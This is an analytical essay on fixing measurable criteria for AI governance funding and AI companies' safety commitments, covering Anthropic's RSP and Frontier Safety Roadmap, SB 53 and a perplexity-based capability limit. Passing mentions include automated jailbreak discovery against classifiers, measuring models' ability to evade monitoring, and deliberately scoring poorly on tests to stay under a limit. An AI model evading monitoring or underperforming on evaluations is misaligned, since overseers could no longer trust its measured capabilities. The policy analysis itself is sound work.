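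Criteria that test for early results can lead funders to drop worthwhile projects that have a low chance of success. If a project has a one-in-eight chance of changing an important law, and only a quarter of successes are visible within two years, seeing nothing by then lowers the chance of eventual success only from 12.5% to about 10%. Stopping all such projects at that point would lose three-quarters of the successes. Funders may also avoid these projects altogether, because an officer whose predictions are public might prefer grants that are likely to show results on time.

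Waiting longer doesn't fully solve the problem. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that forecasts of ten years or more were often too imprecise to judge. Prieto found no clear relationship between accuracy and time horizon at Open Philanthropy, but only 13% of its predictions looked four or more years ahead, and staff may have avoided distant events that seemed hard to predict.

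It is better to judge a portfolio of grants together than to judge each one alone. If a funder expects one success in eight, a single failure is almost no evidence that it misjudged the odds. If it makes 24 such grants and their outcomes are independent, it should expect three successes. The chance of having none is (7/8)²⁴, or about 4%, so no successes would be good evidence that the funder had been too optimistic. The funder has to decide in advance which grants belong to the portfolio and what counts as a success, or it could later leave out the failures.

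However, a funder can learn less from a portfolio than those figures suggest. A funder whose real success rate was one in 16 would have a 79% chance of at least one success in 24 grants, which it could mistake for vindication. AI policy grants also tend to fail together. If a new government opposes AI regulation, a dozen groups working on separate bills may all miss their targets. Counting successes is also a poor way to measure value if one success could be worth more than all the others combined.

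A funder can get some information earlier by recording several predictions for each grant. In 2025, Lewars's firm worked with a climate advocacy group on a list of targets in the US Congress. The group gave itself a 25% chance of protecting certain energy funding, 60% for preserving tax credits for geothermal and nuclear power, and 65% for passing a bipartisan bill on permits. Missing one target would mean little, but missing all three should worry the funder, since the chance of that would be about 11% if the outcomes were independent. The true chance was probably higher because all three depended on the same Congress.

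Accurate predictions don't show that the grants were worth making. An officer could correctly predict that twenty think tanks would hire analysts and publish reports, even if nobody used the reports. The funder therefore still needs some predictions about outcomes, although it should expect many of them to turn out wrong.

### What AI governance funders publish

Longview's *Grantmaking* describes a process with many of the parts needed to set criteria in advance. Longview, which advises philanthropists on AI and other global risks, says its recommendations include quantitative predictions, the best case against each grant and a plan for monitoring it. Its staff later compare the grant's performance with their expectations. But the page shows no scored predictions, so outsiders can't tell how accurate the predictions have been or whether a poor result has ever led Longview to stop funding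 a project.

*What we learned from our renewals process* describes how the European AI Fund, which supports civil society groups working on AI policy, scored renewal applications against five weighted criteria. The fund shared the criteria with grantees as part of the application process, so applicants could see how it would choose between them. However, such criteria need not specify what a project must achieve by a certain date.

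Coefficient Giving has the longest public record, but the main accuracy figures from 2022 combine AI with subjects as different as hen welfare and COVID-19 vaccines. Readers can't tell from them whether its staff can predict the results of AI governance grants.

Lewars says he rarely sees clear, measurable targets in advocacy and policy work, especially in AI safety and governance. He sells advice on monitoring, so he has an interest in finding that donors need more of it. He also cites a survey by the think tank Future Matters, in which 13 of 22 major donors couldn't tell whether AI governance work achieves anything. Four of the six donors who worked at leading AI companies were among them. Funders may keep better private records. Coefficient Giving could publish combined scores for its AI governance predictions, and the number overdue, without naming grantees.

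## How fixed criteria change the behaviour they measure

A funder that agrees on criteria with a grantee usually hopes to change what the grantee does. Outsiders who write criteria for an AI company may change its behaviour too, whether or not they mean to.

The main danger is that a measure tends to lose its value once people aim at it, which is known as Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when policymakers use them for control.

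Suppose a company's security team splits 100 hours a week equally between preventing the theft of model weights and fixing everyday weaknesses. Suppose also that the protection from each job equals the square root of the hours spent on it, because the first hours do the most good. Total protection is √50 + √50, or about 14.1. Then someone publishes a criterion that counts only protection against weight theft, and the team moves to a split of 90 hours and 10. Protection against weight theft rises by a third, from 7.1 to 9.5, but total protection falls by about a tenth, to 12.6.

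The criterion would have done good if the company had responded by paying for 40 extra hours instead of taking them from other work. A target's effect depends on where the extra effort comes from and on how much of what matters the target leaves out, so Goodhart's law doesn't imply that targets always backfire.

### Meeting the letter of a requirement

The ASL-3 security standard in Anthropic's RSP seems to have changed the company's security work in two ways as it prepared to meet the standard. Karnofsky says the standard made the company build up its security capacity faster, which he thinks was good. It also concentrated the work on a handful of measures, especially limits on how quickly data can leave the company's network, which make it hard to copy something as large as a set of model weights without anyone noticing.

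Karnofsky considers these limits a reasonable bet, but not obviously the best use of the effort. He thinks Anthropic probably met the easier reading of the standard, which left out sophisticated insiders, even without the limits. He has a similar doubt about the work on jailbreaks, because the policy led Anthropic to protect a few subjects very strongly when moderate protection across many might have been better.

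He expects this problem to be worst when the people doing the work think a requirement is unreasonable, because they will then try to satisfy its wording rather than its purpose.

### Requirements too distant to motivate anyone

A more demanding requirement can produce less effort. Karnofsky saw this when Anthropic turned to the next level, ASL-4, which people generally understood to require protection against state-backed hackers. The staff could gamble on ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement wouldn't apply soon. He compares this to running five kilometres, which he does faster when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record.

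A company can have more reason to work on an achievable requirement than on a nearly impossible one. Suppose a year of extra work would raise the chance of meeting the achievable requirement from 40% to 80%, but the chance of meeting the nearly impossible one only from 1% to 2%. Even if missing the second would do the company ten times as much harm, the work would be worth four times as much on the first (0.4 × 1 against 0.01 × 10). The company may also find it easier to argue that its model hasn't crossed the threshold that requires protections than to build them.

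Karnofsky concludes that goals should be ambitious but achievable. This is good advice for motivating people, but what a company can achieve in two years may not be enough to make its models safe. The old requirements at least stated what their authors thought safety would take. Version 3.4 of the RSP keeps many such standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Readers can therefore still compare Anthropic's plans with what it thinks is necessary, but Anthropic no longer has to act on the difference.

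### Whether enforcement makes promises weaker

If breaking a promise has legal consequences, a company has a reason to promise less. California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their published safety frameworks since January 2026, so there is some evidence on whether companies do promise less.

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, though Karnofsky had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law. In a footnote to the RSP, Anthropic also says that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense and handles statutory definitions, such as SB 53's, in separate compliance frameworks. Both points make it less likely that fear of the law weakened the RSP. But a company worried about enforcement would also want to keep its more ambitious promises out of the document the state can enforce.

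Legislators can probably limit how much companies weaken their promises by defining key terms themselves. OpenAI's documents use two death tolls to define severe harm, and the lower one, more than 50, comes from SB 53, so OpenAI couldn't choose a more convenient figure. However, SB 53 leaves most of the protections to the companies.

None of this establishes much about the law's effect. A better test would compare how frameworks changed after January at companies above and below the law's revenue threshold of $500 million. SaferAI already scores firm promises higher than hedged ones, so its graders could check whether the wording softened more at the companies the law covers. Large companies differ from small ones in other ways, so the graders could also check whether the gap between the two groups was already growing in 2025.

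### When the science isn't ready

Some people object to demanding concrete criteria while researchers still know so little about dangerous AI. They argue that companies will choose whatever they can easily count, such as answers to biology questions, and that the resulting number may distract everyone from harder questions, such as whether a model has hidden goals. Anthropic partly accepts this objection. According to version 3.4 of its policy, it can't yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It instead recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, but concedes that they may have very different ideas of what counts as one.

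Opponents of regulation can also use high standards of evidence to delay it. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that industries used calls for more evidence to delay rules on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. An AI company could do the same by insisting that nobody restrict its models until a criterion for catastrophe has been met, by which time it might be too late.

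The best reply to the first objection is that vague criteria are convenient too. A company that only has to make a "strong argument" can usually find one it considers strong. Mowshowitz sympathises with companies that don't know where all their red lines will be, but he thinks it's a bad sign if they can't name any. An observer who can't yet register a number can register a process instead. For example, she could require an outside group to propose a test by June, and say what protections apply until it does.

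On delay, the tobacco case partly supports fixing criteria. In 1954 American cigarette makers publicly maintained that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, and promised to support research. If they had also had to say what evidence would count as proof, they would have found it harder to keep asking for more. But if criteria require only proof of harm, a company can still gain time just by keeping the evidence inconclusive. It can't do this if the criteria also say what happens when the evidence is inconclusive.

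### A limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's leaders proposed a new yardstick in November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should use perplexity to compare their models and inform shared safety standards. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, then

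loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Lower perplexity is better. Pachocki published the perplexity of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured after pretraining, and acknowledged that this would help competitors see where OpenAI stood.

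OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that companies adopt common limits and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rest only partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026). On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) quotes Altman as adding that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increased and human abilities grew.

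The proposal has advantages. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has remained useful while many tests of AI ability have become obsolete. Perplexity also reflects improvements in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. Ajeya Cotra of METR called it a "natural metric" for limits (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

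Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, saw serious drawbacks in using loss as the basis for a limit. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to do things such as solve science problems and write code. Some of the figures appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply:

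| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on a capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89 without better safeguards, the agreement would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had almost the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI's published losses also changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved greatly by GPT-6.2.

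Kaplan thinks the measure is easy to game, because a company can move its score by changing how it trains a model or formats the test. A cap on loss would also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Goodhart's law would predict this, since a company could respect the limit and make progress in other ways. According to Lorica, Anthropic also points out that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

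These are strong objections to a limit based on loss alone, but that isn't quite what Pachocki proposed. A combined rule would put a model over the limit if its loss fell below 0.89 or its index score rose above 140. This rule would have caught o1, o3 and GPT-4.5. To evade it, a company would have to keep the model's loss up and its index score down, and keeping the score down would mean either making a weaker product or deliberately doing poorly on the tests.

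Comparing companies is harder because each currently measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the trends. An independent body could keep a secret collection of text, run every company's models on it and score them per character, since companies divide text into tokens differently. Keeping the text secret would make it harder to tune a model to the test, but the companies would have to give the body access to unreleased models.

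Even with perfect measurements, a limit on loss wouldn't correspond to any particular danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. If he was right, the companies would have to choose each limit without knowing what a model just short of it could do.

Anthropic prefers a combination of measures. According to oaoage, Kaplan's reply proposes tracking overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of Anthropic's research AI performs, how well the company oversees AI agents, and how it allocates computing power. Anthropic plans to have embedded outside evaluators monitor such figures. A company could game these measures as well. Under a limit on AI's share of research, for example,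 it could have a person approve each step and count the work as human.

No yardstick can settle what counts as "sufficient safeguards" in Altman and Brockman's proposal either, though developers are supposed to demonstrate them before passing each threshold. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, quotes this principle and dismisses the whole proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh, because a limit that can rise still constrains a company if the conditions for raising it are fixed. But the word "sufficient" doesn't fix them, so somebody has to define it before a company reaches the first limit.

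### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

In February 2026, Anthropic set non-binding goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, most of them with a target date. The goals are meant to coordinate large projects across departments. Anthropic may change them, but says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious merely because the company failed to meet it.

Karnofsky thinks the fear of embarrassment can put enough pressure on people, and he has seen something like this with Anthropic's report on its ASL-3 protections. When staff considered weakening a safeguard, somebody often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. For the Roadmap, the people who would do the work were also asked whether each goal was feasible and when the company might regret having set it.

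Three of the goals show how well this works as a registration. Anthropic's *Previous goals* preserves their original wording.

| | Finding jailbreaks | Extreme security | Claude's Constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observable | An internal method matches or beats all bug bounty participants together | An inventory of the components needed to work under extreme security, with a first analysis of costs and timelines | An up-to-date public text, checks on training data, and thoroughly tested alignment assessments |
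| Date | 1 January 2027 | 15 May 2026, later moved to 30 September | 1 October 2026 |
| Evidence | An internal report comparing the findings | No public document required | System cards and Risk Reports |
| Judge | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Baseline | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, though existing practice was "already fairly similar" |
| Anthropic's verdict | Completed 6 October | "Broadly achieved" | Retired 19 October |

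The jailbreak goal has the clearest result. Anthropic built an automated system and compared it with outside bounty participants on eight questions and three generations of Anthropic's classifiers. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

In February, Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed, so the target wasn't obviously easy. The goal covered classifiers for both chemical and biological weapons, but the published comparison covers only biological ones. The 24 results also aren't fully independent, because they come from the same eight questions. An outsider given the submissions could check the comparison fairly easily. The bug bounty isn't a baseline for measuring the Roadmap's effect, since Anthropic might have built the same system without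 a public goal.

For its extreme-security goal, Anthropic first promised to choose and start one to three ambitious research projects by 1 April. On 2 April it reported that it had started two. One was a small prototype of how the company could work under conditions such as isolated networks. The prototype's first phase was due on 15 May, but on 5 May Anthropic moved the date to 30 September. It said it wanted the same people to work on more general security improvements, which it expected to do more good in the meantime.

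That may well have been the right decision. A rigid commitment would have discouraged this kind of adjustment, and Anthropic announced the change before the date passed. In October the company reported that it had built prototype environments and an inventory of the necessary controls, but had put little work into physical security. It didn't separately report the cost and timeline analysis, so a reader can't confirm from the update that the first phase was complete. Anthropic also reported finishing a prototype for the second project, a system for verifying that outputs come from a particular set of model weights.

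The goal on Claude's Constitution, the document that describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave, is harder to grade. Anthropic says it kept the public text current and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its assessments. But it tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it intended. It also stopped its routine checks of training data because they had found nothing that other reviews missed. On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, it retired the goal without recording it as met or missed.

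Stopping a useless check is sensible, and a company that kept running it just to earn a pass would illustrate Goodhart's law. But Anthropic could have stopped the check and still recorded that it had met some parts of the goal and fallen short on testing. In July, it had also made what it called a clarification to one of the terms. Anthropic had originally committed to updating the public Constitution within 90 days of relevant internal updates. Under the new wording, the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the updated text. If staff revised the text on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 June, the deadline would move from the beginning of April to the end of August.

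Two other goals have come due. Anthropic finished an internal report on data retention on 29 March, three days early, and then decided not to set a follow-up goal, which the original wording allowed. Its policy proposals were due on 1 July, and on 8 July it declared that its Advanced AI Framework fulfilled that goal. The archive lists every goal as completed, fulfilled or retired, and none as missed. Anthropic may be setting goals it can reach, as Karnofsky recommends, or it may be grading itself generously.

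The next date is 15 December, when Anthropic is due to publish a policy proposal on embedded evaluators. By 1 January it aims to have a system that investigates cyber attacks with little or no human involvement. It also aims by then to keep central records of all its critical AI development and have AI check them. On 15 January it has to publish either a proposal for controlling the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided not to, so it is unlikely to miss that goal unless it publishes nothing.

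The Roadmap has contained no dated goal for alignment since October. Anthropic says it is reconsidering which alignment goals would be most useful. This gives some support to the worry about convenient measures, because alignment is the area where researchers have the most trouble measuring success, and the company has kept its dated goals for security and misuse, where progress is easier to observe.

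### Fixing the rules and leaving the details open

Economists have faced a similar problem with pre-analysis plans. Olken (2015) explained in *Promises and Perils of Pre-Analysis Plans* that later analyses often depend on the results of earlier ones. If a study has five stages, each with three possible results, a complete plan would have to cover 3⁵, or 243, possible sequences. An adaptive plan instead fixes a rule for choosing the next step and leaves the details until the researchers have the earlier results.

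Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020), in *In Praise of Moderation*, recommended short pre-analysis plans for most experiments, because strict ones can discourage researchers from exploring what they didn't expect. They thought more detail may be worthwhile when someone involved in the study has a vested interest. They also suggested reporting the results of the planned analyses separately from the final paper, so that researchers can follow new ideas in the paper without hiding those results.

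Anthropic clearly has a vested interest in its own grades, but it also works in a field where a detailed plan can become obsolete within months. That suggests fixing the rules for changing and grading a goal quite strictly, while leaving the technical methods open. With invented numbers, the Constitution goal might have included this:

> Anthropic will check 1,000 training examples against the Constitution every month. If three checks in a row find nothing that other reviews missed, it will check once a quarter instead. If any check finds a serious conflict, monthly checks will resume. On 1 October an outside evaluator will mark each part of the goal as met or missed, even if Anthropic has replaced the goal by then.

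Under this rule, Anthropic could have cut back the checks without abandoning the goal, and readers would have had a verdict on the target date. The rule has weaknesses, because Anthropic would still choose which examples to check, and whoever wrote the rule might not foresee the next good reason for a change. If such a reason came up, Anthropic could depart from the rule, but the evaluator would mark the affected part as missed, and Anthropic would have to explain why missing it was better.
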